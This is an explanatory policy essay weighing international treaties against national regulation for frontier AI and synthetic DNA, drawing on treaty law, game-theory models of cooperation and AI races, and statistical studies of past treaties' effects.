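# Global coordination versus national regulation for AI and biotechnology: what international agreements can realistically achieve

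## Treaties, national laws and the two technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genetic material, and much of it depends on companies that make DNA to order. Governments worry about both because some of the harm that misuse or accidents could cause would spread to other countries. An outbreak can spread between continents, and a copied AI model can run on suitable computers anywhere. A government can respond by passing laws at home, agreeing rules with other governments, or both. States have already made international agreements on, for example, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer, with widely varying results. Advocates of new treaties argue that dangers that cross borders need international rules. Sceptics reply that treaties arrive late, require little, and often lack the states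 that matter most.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most of the rules for making and leaving treaties are in a 1969 treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which took effect in 1980.

Diplomats first negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. Adoption requires the agreement of all the negotiating states or, at an international conference, two-thirds of those present and voting. States then sign the treaty, but for most large treaties, signing does not yet bind them to its terms. A state that signs subject to ratification shows only that it is willing to continue the process. In the meantime, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

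Ratification is the later act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding, usually by handing a formal document to an agreed custodian such as the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty will need. Approval can be hard to get; the US Constitution, for example, requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

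Even then, the treaty binds no state until it enters into force. Treaties with many members commonly require a set number of ratifications first, and some require that these include a certain category of states. If the treaty sets no condition, every negotiating state must consent before it enters into force. Requiring particular states to ratify protects early joiners from being bound while important states stay out, but it also lets those important states block the whole treaty. A State Party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force.

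The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, shows how long a treaty can take. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, negotiations began in 1980, the treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and it entered into force in April 1997. In early 2024 it had 193 States Parties. Israel had signed but not ratified it, so it was not bound as a party, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor ratified it.

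A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. On paper, the duty on these States Parties is strict, since they must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use their own national law as an excuse for failing to. But a DNA company or an AI developer answers to the law of the country where it operates, so a treaty about what companies do has little effect until each State Party has written it into national law. Some treaties are "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply them directly. For the rest, the Congressional Research Service (2015), which advises the US Congress, explains that the implementing legislation controls in American courts. Treaties and national laws are therefore less opposed than the usual framing suggests. National laws are needed with or without a treaty, and the disagreement is over whether governments will pass good enough ones if no treaty obliges them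 to.

States can also leave a treaty on any terms it sets for withdrawal. If it sets none, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. When one party commits a serious breach, the others may, by unanimous agreement, suspend or end the treaty, either with that state alone or among all parties. This remedy is awkward for a safety rule, because releasing everyone else from a ban on dangerous work does little to punish the state that broke it.

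### Declarations and voluntary accords

Governments make many agreements that skip these steps. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a nonbinding agreement as one between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern. A government that breaks such an agreement incurs no legal responsibility for the breach. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties intended to bind themselves, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require the parties to an international agreement to be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations. A voluntary accord between a government and a group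 of companies therefore does not qualify.

Bradley and his co-authors collected more than three thousand nonbinding US agreements, and they attribute the trend mostly to domestic causes. A president can make such an agreement on practically any topic without asking Congress. Meanwhile, presidents have sent the Senate fewer and fewer treaties. Bill Clinton's administration sent about 23 a year, George W. Bush's about 12, and Barack Obama's about 5, while Joe Biden's had sent three in all by the end of 2022. Asked in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Any plan that needs American ratification would face the same difficulty.

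Nonbinding agreements can be useful. International law has no police force, so even binding agreements rest largely on reciprocity and on each state's concern for its reputation, which is why Bradley and colleagues find that the two kinds often work in similar ways. A government that chooses a nonbinding agreement mainly gives up durability, because its successor can drop the commitment without notice and without breaking any law.

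### How frontier AI and synthetic DNA are made

Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model and releases it, either by selling access over the internet or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after an open release the developer cannot revise its earlier design choices, and copies become hard to trace. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT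 for AI*, a government can control access to the chips, require notice before a large training run, inspect data centres, and require safety tests before release. Most of these measures depend on frontier training remaining huge and visible, as Belfield assumes it will. This assumption may be weakening, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training and from extra compute at the time of use.

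To obtain synthetic DNA, a researcher copies a genetic sequence from a database or designs a new one, then sends it to a provider, which returns physical strands that a laboratory can assemble into genes. The price has fallen from about $25 per base pair (one "letter" of the sequence) in 1999 to under $0.15, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Benchtop machines can now make stretches several thousand letters long without a provider. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) cites a 2007 study that identified where to intervene: the commercial providers, the owners of benchtop machines, and the users with their institutions. Most effort has gone into synthesis screening, in which providers compare each order with sequences of known dangerous agents and check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening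 standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares guidance from 2024 and 2025, which calls for identity checks on every customer and proof of a legitimate use when the sequence is worrying.

### Where a national law falls short

DNA synthesis shows the limits of national law most clearly. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, built a working poliovirus from synthetic material, without starting from a live virus. Berman (2026) argues in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that because customers can order across borders and outbreaks can spread, every country's security depends on the least regulated one. Even a country with perfect screening remains exposed to a virus assembled where nobody screens. AI presents a similar problem. Once a developer in one country publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can download them,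 and a country that regulates only its own developers has no protection against models released abroad.

Production can move as well. Screening takes software and expert staff, and because those costs are largely fixed while the price of DNA keeps falling, the burden grows each year, especially for small firms. If one country makes screening compulsory and its neighbours do not, Berman expects some customers to order from abroad. Customers can easily send a DNA order to another country, but no developer would move a large data centre because of a new reporting rule. The one Belfield imagines for a frontier training run in 2030 would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants. Still, a developer can rent compute abroad or build its next site in a country with looser rules.

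The fear of losing ground to other countries can deter a government from regulating even if no business actually moves abroad. Berman argues that a government acting alone risks a catastrophe if it regulates too little and hands the industry to competitors if it regulates too much. She expects most countries to hesitate for this reason. Governments are also tempted to free-ride on other states' restraint. A state with no screening law keeps its companies' costs down and still gains whatever safety its neighbours' laws produce.

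Berman takes the weakest-link argument to support rules in every country, including those with little or no biotechnology industry, since any unregulated country might become a safe haven. That follows only if a person in the safe haven can obtain the dangerous thing there. If a few states hold nearly all the providers, and those providers screen every customer wherever the order comes from, a would-be attacker in an unregulated country still has to get past one of them, and rules in the few supplying states provide most of the protection. Obtaining it locally becomes more plausible as benchtop machines spread, and is already possible for an AI model with published weights. So whether a risk calls for a very wide treaty or a narrow one depends heavily on how concentrated production is and how long it will stay that way.

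### What national law does better

Despite these gaps, national law has one large advantage over a screening treaty, since a government can adopt it without anyone else's consent. Berman describes it as the only current source of binding tools on DNA screening. A ministry can issue guidance faster than a legislature can pass a statute and can revise it when the science changes, which matters in fields where a list of dangerous sequences goes out of date.

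States also have officials to enforce their laws. They can license providers, send inspectors, fine companies, withhold research money or prosecute. For AI, Belfield suggests that a government could also refuse to let a developer amass large numbers of advanced chips unless the developer submits to oversight. International bodies have little of this capacity. The organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff. It can inspect facilities, suspend some of a member's rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures to the other members, and take the gravest cases to the UN Security Council. National authorities remain responsible for punishing companies.

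Large economies can also use their own laws to influence companies abroad, which small countries can't do. If a large economy admits only DNA sellers who screen, foreign companies that want its customers have a strong commercial reason to comply. Berman compares this with the European Union's data-protection law, which changed how companies handle data around the world.

National governments can also undo rules quickly. In the United States, a presidential order made voluntary screening guidance a condition of federal research funding. Another order reversed this in mid-2025, and Epstein and colleagues describe the way forward as uncertain. If a treaty had required the United States to keep the condition, dropping it would have been a breach, though it is unclear how much that would have influenced the government.

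### The three outcomes

Proposals for governing the two technologies mostly aim at one of these:

1. **A near-universal treaty.** Almost every state in the world joins and takes on the same duties. For DNA, each State Party would have to make its providers screen.
2. **A producer agreement.** The few states that make most of the regulated thing, whether AI chips, frontier models or synthetic DNA, settle rules among themselves. The agreement may be binding or not.
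3. **Aligned national laws.** Each state legislates for itself, but the laws resemble one another closely enough, through shared technical standards or plain imitation, that a company gains little by moving.

Berman would prefer the near-universal treaty in principle. She thinks existing treaties already provide its legal basis but doubts that states could now reach consensus on clarifying or extending them. In the meantime she recommends "clubs" of willing states, whose combined market power could set a standard that outsiders end up following. Belfield starts with domestic rules for frontier AI. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor those rules, and an agreement on chips would bar any state without a certified regime from importing the most advanced ones. He acknowledges that this may take years or decades. Both writers treat the outcomes partly as stages, which is reasonable,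 but one stage need not lead to the next. Berman concedes that states outside a club may not see it as legitimate, and a wider treaty would later have to win over those same states.

A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to do what they would not have done otherwise. Membership alone is a poor measure of depth, because a treaty can attract nearly every state by requiring almost nothing. Deeper treaties need verification, which means ways for parties to check that the others are complying, such as declarations, inspections and technical monitoring. A state that gives up something valuable will want to know that its rivals have done so too.

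Very different kinds of evidence help show which outcome is realistic for which risk. Game theory predicts when states gain by joining an agreement and keeping to it, given assumptions about what they want. Statistical studies compare states that joined past treaties with states that stayed out, and histories of single treaties add detail that the averages omit. Counts of who makes chips, AI models and synthetic DNA indicate how many governments would be needed for an agreement among producers. The negotiating record up to late 2026 is the best guide to what those governments will sign, and technical trials bear on whether anyone could check compliance. National laws already in force offer a more direct test, because researchers can observe how far their effects spread abroad.

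## What game theory predicts about joining and promising

Free-riding and safe havens are both problems of incentives, which economists can analyze with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Because states join treaties only by consent, economists look for self-enforcing treaties, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Most of their work concerns pollution, where one state's restraint also benefits all the others. The economist Scott Barrett helped found this approach with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and four years later published a version that needs little more than arithmetic.

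### Why stable treaties stay small

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models identical states that each decide whether to restrain themselves. In the simplest case, every state gains b for each state that restrains itself, itself included, and a state that restrains itself loses c. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Because b is smaller than c, each state does better without restraint whatever the others do, but all would be better off if every state restrained itself.

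A treaty helps because its members decide together. If k members restrain themselves, each gains k times b and gives up c, so restraint is worthwhile once k times b is at least c. The stable group is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. Suppose there are 190 states, b is 1 and c is 3.5. Three members would each gain 3 and give up 3.5, so they would not restrain themselves. Four members would each gain 4 and give up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would lose its net gain, so it stays.

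A fifth state has no such reason to join. It gets 4 outside the treaty without restraining itself and would net only 1.5 inside. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and each of the 186 outsiders gets eight times as much as a member. If all 190 states restrained themselves, each would get 186.5. In total, the four-member treaty captures about 2 percent of the possible gain. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), which reviews this literature, calls the result "grim" and attributes it to free-riding.

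Large treaties can be stable in the model, but only when they achieve little. If c rises to 189.5, states gain from restraint only when all 190 take part, so none can leave without ending the treaty. Each state then gains 0.5. Barrett concludes that all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

The gain from a treaty is also small when states would have acted without one, which makes that conclusion less gloomy than it sounds. Barrett counts protecting the ozone layer as such a case. The benefits of banning the chemicals that damage it were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to states outside it. Synthesis screening may be similar for a large country that takes the risk of a pandemic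 seriously, since checking orders costs little compared with an outbreak. A government that thinks such an attack very unlikely would see b as smaller than c.

### Keeping the promise

In the model so far, members do what they promised. Barrett assumed this deliberately, because scholars disagreed about whether treaties need penalties for cheating. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states mostly comply out of respect for the rule that treaties bind. Even with perfect compliance, Barrett found that the stable group was small, because states remained free not to join.

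Barrett also considered states that meet repeatedly and can punish one another. Standard results for repeated games show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size, for example by threatening to abandon restraint permanently if anyone cheats. He doubts that a large group would carry out such a threat. In the example, 189 states would each have to give up 186.5 per round to punish one offender, and they would sooner renegotiate. Among four members, a milder threat is believable. The offender makes amends by restraining itself alone for a round, which gives the other three 1 each, more than the 0.5 they would get by resuming the treaty at once. This result depends on which punishments states can use. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, propose strategies for repeated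 games that they describe as self-enforcing, so the limit on group size is open to dispute.

Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter its members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. This holds only if the other members notice the cheating. They can easily see whether a power station has closed, but they may not detect a secret training run or an unscreened DNA order.

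Matching commitments do not remove the difficulty either. A state that makes one promises to restrain itself more as other states do more, which gives those states a reason to act. But *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* concedes that if states are free to go back on these promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and everyone returns to the original level of emissions.

### Penalties and the tipping point

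A penalty for staying out can change the result. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, so that each outsider loses t for every member. If m other states have joined, a state that joins them gets b times (m + 1), minus c. A state that stays out gets b times m, minus t times m. A state therefore does at least as well by joining once m reaches (c − b)/t. If t is 0.05 and the other numbers are unchanged, this threshold is 2.5 divided by 0.05, or 50 other states.

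| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff outside, no penalty | Payoff outside, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 | 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 95 |
| 189 | 186.5 | 189 | 179.55 |

The tipping point is fifty members. Below that, a state does better outside the treaty, so a treaty with twenty members would tend to lose them. At fifty, joining and staying out are equally good. Above fifty, each new member increases the penalty on the states still outside, until every state has joined and none faces the penalty. There are now two stable outcomes, an empty treaty and a universal one, and the states' problem is to coordinate on the better one.

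The treaty can help them by entering into force only when fifty-one states have ratified, so that early joiners have no obligations until enough others have joined to make membership worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a similar idea in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a shared goal. Groups tried the link less often when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point than when a single vote could impose it, but they coordinated better and ended up better off overall. Laboratory players don't answer to voters or export industries, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic of the rule than for how governments would behave.

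A trade ban hurts both sides, but the figure of fifty also assumes that members lose nothing by imposing the penalty. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on Barrett's later work, includes a version in which each member also loses something for every state still outside. If that loss is 0.05 as well, the tipping point in the example rises from 50 to 120. Outsiders may also retaliate with tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg show that retaliation makes the linked game more likely to be another prisoner's dilemma, in which the penalty achieves nothing. They criticise the economist William Nordhaus for assuming, in his proposal for a "climate club", that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns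 that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

If a few states control something that everyone else needs, each member can impose a much larger penalty. At a t of 1, the tipping point falls to three members. Belfield's proposal to withhold advanced chips from states without a certified safety regime relies on this leverage. Withholding chips should work best on states that must import them. A rival that can make its own chips faces a much smaller penalty, and its restraint may matter most.

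### When states differ in size

The basic model treats every state as identical, which Barrett admits they "most certainly are not," so it understates what a producer agreement can do. In the example, a treaty with two members would cover about 1 percent of the problem. Suppose instead that two states each make 45 percent of the regulated thing, so that restraint by either one gives every state 85.5 of the possible 190. If restraint costs each producer 100, neither will act alone. If both act, each gains 171, or 71 after costs, and neither can leave without ending the deal. The stable group still has only two members, but it delivers 90 percent of the possible protection.

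The other 188 states get that protection without holding back themselves. This matters little while they make only a tenth of the regulated product, but it matters more if production can move to them. The cost of 100 is also an assumption. Concentration reduces the number of states that must agree, but no agreement between the two producing states would be stable if each expected to lose more than 171 by holding back, for instance because it saw military value in the technology.

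Climate economists have made the same point about large polluters. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, but splitting the UN climate talks into regional blocs would not. It predicts that emissions would still fall even if the talks among large emitters produced two or three competing treaties.

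### How national efforts combine

So far, we have assumed that each state's restraint adds a fixed amount to everyone's safety. Many shared risks work differently, and the number of states a treaty needs depends on how their efforts combine.

For weakest-link risks, like the one Berman sees in DNA synthesis, the least careful state determines the outcome. Smallpox eradication is a standard example, because the disease had to disappear from every country before any could safely stop vaccinating. In Barrett's model of eradication, a state that eliminates the disease while it persists elsewhere ends up worse off. If every other state has eliminated it, the last one gains by doing the same. No state can free-ride, because none benefits until all have acted. A treaty with many members can then be both demanding and stable, as long as every state values the result more than its own costs. States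 that cannot afford their part need help more than punishment.

Engineered viruses and dangerous AI models with published weights are both weakest-link problems, since one unscreened order or one release can be enough to cause harm. For frontier AI, the weakest link is one of the few states that can currently train such models.

Uncertainty weakens states' incentive to cooperate on a weakest-link risk. States eradicating smallpox knew what counted as success. But when nobody knows the threshold for a catastrophe, coordination turns back into a cooperation problem, according to the Bochum slides, because no state can tell whether its own extra effort would make the difference. The most advanced AI raises this problem because nobody knows how much care is enough.

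For other risks, the sum of efforts matters, as in Barrett's basic model. AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks are examples, since each country that protects its networks and prosecutes offenders reduces the total somewhat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the corresponding temptation to free-ride on others' investments in safety. Ordinary disease control is similar, and *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the pollution models to it. In that paper, members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. DNA screening can belong to either group, depending on the attacker. A determined attacker looks for a provider that doesn't screen, while an impulsive one may give up after the first refusal, in which case every provider that screens lowers the risk.

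One state acting alone can address a third group of risks. A single country could develop a vaccine against an engineered virus, write good screening software or discover a reliable way to control advanced AI systems, and everyone could use the result. If the country's own benefit exceeds the cost, it will act without a treaty. Agreements are then useful mainly for sharing the result and splitting the cost. AI control would no longer belong in this group if the safe method turned out to be slow or expensive, because each developer would then have to choose to use it.

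### Deep treaties and wide ones

Nearly every state has joined some treaties, and members mostly comply with them, which seems to contradict the models. In 1996, political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little beyond what states would have done anyway. They reasoned that the deeper the commitment, the more a state gains by breaking it, so a deep treaty needs strong enforcement, which states are unwilling or unable to provide. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, quote their example of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean. The plan won consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased.

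Another political scientist, Michael Gilligan, replied in 2004 that this trade-off depends on an unstated assumption that every member must accept the same level of obligation. If two states will each accept 10 units of restraint and a third will accept only 2, a treaty with one common standard can have two members and a total of 20, or three members and a total of 6. If each state may accept its own level, all three can join and the total is 22.

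Gilligan's argument is sound for risks where states' efforts add up. It is much weaker where the least careful state determines the outcome, because a lighter duty for the third state leaves the risk in place. It also fits military races poorly, because two rivals will rarely agree that one of them may do less. For DNA, a treaty could require full screening from states that host providers and only customs checks or reporting from the rest. This would give up little protection as long as production stays concentrated.

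Bernauer and colleagues add that a treaty's depth has several parts, which should affect membership differently. Precise obligations, monitoring and enforcement make membership more demanding, so they should deter states from joining, while money, technical help and a fair way to settle disputes also add depth but should attract states. Testing whether real treaties follow this pattern requires statistical analysis.

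A large membership can also make a treaty harder to update and enforce after it has begun. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, accept that the world trade system was both deep and wide at its founding, and cite Gilligan's observation that its founders left no trace of a debate between the two. But the system works by consensus, so each new member gains a veto over new rules and, in part, over the enforcement of old ones. The United States used this power to block appointments to the trade system's appeal court, which had one judge left by December 2019. Such vetoes are a problem for rules on AI and synthetic biology, which have to change as the technology does. States could avoid this by agreeing at the start to let a majority or a technical body update the details.

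### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Sceptics of AI agreements usually describe the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025) makes this case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. He argues that developers gain by racing whatever their rivals do, and that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because its civilian and military uses are inseparable and the cost of entry is low. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But two states already at war had little reason to hold back, so the example is weaker evidence about rivals at peace.

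Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the sceptics have chosen the wrong game. They accept the usual argument for racing to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every task), which is that whoever builds it first could dominate the others militarily. But a technology that powerful might also provoke an attack before it was finished, and its makers might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that each state would therefore prefer not to race, provided the other held back too. They call this a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination problem. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

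With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification need not be perfect. However, the result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and below 2 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing is rational, in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

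Whether the race is one game or the other therefore depends on how governments weigh the dangers against the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find where one turns into the other. In their two-state model, a state that races is likelier to win but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, and the catastrophe would strike both. They measure its cost against the value of winning safely. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to succeed. Their formulas then give three ranges:

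- Below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both racing and both pausing are stable, so trust decides.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage drops to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce an outcome in which the leader pauses out of caution and the other races to overtake it.

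The formulas give the conditions under which a pause would be stable, but they cannot establish whether those conditions hold today. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and government action since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share safety test results. President Trump has since rescinded it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model, in which two states each make a single choice, leaves out elections and rivalries inside governments. They also expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

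In a trust dilemma, believing that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be responding to a race that China has not fully entered, though Chinese planners could reasonably respond to American statements by entering it.

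AI also involves several different games, though both sides of this dispute tend to treat it as one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, adopting safe practices as a trust problem, and choosing technical standards as a pure coordination problem. Two governments could therefore easily agree on how to test models and still refuse to limit how they are trained.

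An agreement's design can change the game as well. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement's stability depends largely on how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by being the first to break it. Inspections can reduce that advantage by catching a violator early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how often inspections would have to succeed. Monitoring must detect secret work often enough to deter it, but the burden must be small enough that both states prefer it to an open race. In the paper's illustrative case, the most monitoring a state would accept produces about one finding every eighteen months. That would deter cheating only if a secret project had to stay exposed to detection for about seven months before it succeeded. If a project could succeed faster, the agreement would break down.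 Even when monitoring meets both conditions, a race remains a second stable outcome.

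## What statistical studies of past treaties found

The models predict that few states will join demanding treaties and that treaties with many members will have little effect on what states do. Researchers can test both predictions on past treaties by counting how many states joined and measuring what those states did afterward.

### Whether treaties change what states do

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) used a method from medicine, where reviewers pool the results of every trial of a drug. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, which gave 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

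Treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman advise caution about new treaties outside trade and finance. They think such treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms.

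Both titles overstate the evidence. Researchers may find no effect because the treaty failed or because they had too little data to detect one. Poirier and Hoffman concede this, writing that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied."

The pooled results are also better evidence of whether treaties work than of how much they achieve. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a treaty cuts pollution by 4 percent. If the standard error is 2 percentage points, Z is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 1 and Z would rise to 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same.

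Even for trade, economists took a long time to find a clear effect. Rose, in *Which International Institutions Promote International Trade?*, analysed more than 50 years of trade among 175 countries. Membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a consistently large positive effect, but membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor did not. Many economists have since disputed his methods. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds a positive effect on average, though the estimates vary widely and some are negative. Drabek and Iwasaki pooled 1,099 estimates of how agreements that protect foreign investors affect investment, and also found a positive average. Customs officers record trade in great detail, but researchers who study weapons programmes have much less data, so when they detect no effect, it is weaker evidence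 that none exists.

Trade treaties also give members access to each other's markets while excluding outsiders, and exporters who profit will lobby their government to stay in. Most safety treaties lack this advantage. It may explain why, as Poirier reports in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, enforcement mechanisms made no difference to trade treaties. A safety treaty that gave its members access to something valuable, such as advanced chips, might benefit in the same way.

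### Enforcement and the size of the forum

In areas other than trade and finance, Hoffman and his co-authors compared treaties with and without four kinds of mechanism. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had better results.

This finding rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones. None of the other 28, which include every security treaty in the sample, had any. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties, which could differ from the other 31 in many ways. Abram and Antonia Chayes, quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006), called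 the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time," and two treaties are too few to prove them wrong.

The study also linked larger negotiating forums to weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship "suggestive" and offer the plausible explanation that negotiators who need consensus weaken the text to accommodate each additional government. In the Nautilus interview, Poirier says results were better with fewer than about five countries. He adds that small groups may be more like-minded, in which case limiting talks to five states would not help if the five were rivals. A treaty's subject could also explain part of the pattern. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD and WTO, which mostly handle economic matters, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. The team planned to look for such patterns before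 seeing the data. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed the number of parties and the type of enforcement among the planned comparisons.

A treaty with a weaker effect on each member can still have a larger total effect if it has more members. Bearce and colleagues point out that if effects shrink as membership grows, the most effective institutions will have limited reach. Suppose five states cut their pollution by 20 percent under one treaty, and 150 states cut theirs by 2 percent under another. If all states pollute equally, the larger treaty cuts three times as much pollution. But if the five produce 90 percent of the world's pollution, their treaty cuts the total by 18 percent and the larger one cuts it by at most 2 percent. The forum-size result is therefore a reason to prefer an agreement among producers only where production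 is concentrated.

### Whether the treaty deserves the credit

All these studies face selection bias, because states choose which treaties to join. A government that already plans to make DNA screening compulsory will readily join a treaty that requires it, and will then comply. A researcher who compares members with non-members will credit the treaty with a law that the government would have passed anyway.

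The best-known dispute over whether treaties change states' behavior concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which obliges states that accept it not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Each member of the Fund decides when to accept it. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, that these states had differed from the rest beforehand, partly in ways that researchers cannot observe directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She used a statistical model to correct for these hidden differences and concluded that accepting the article had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded by comparing states that had accepted Article VIII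 with similar states that had not, and they still found an effect.

Neither method is conclusive, because matching can balance only measured characteristics, and correcting for hidden differences depends on assumptions that are hard to check. But a treaty that only screens can still be useful. If a government with something to hide would refuse inspections, a government that accepts them gives its rivals a reason to trust it.

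Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in Hoffman and colleagues' review, including more child labour and poorer human rights ratings. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no non-members for comparison and must rely on differences in when states joined or on trends before and after. Statistics are therefore least informative about near-universal treaties, the kind many advocates want for AI and biotechnology.

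Hoffman and his team found the largest effects when researchers measured from signing. The effects were much smaller at ratification, and the team found none at entry into force, Hoffman reports in an article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. The team interprets this to mean that publicity and contact between officials during negotiations change behaviour more than the later legal obligation does. If so, a nonbinding declaration might achieve much of what a treaty does.

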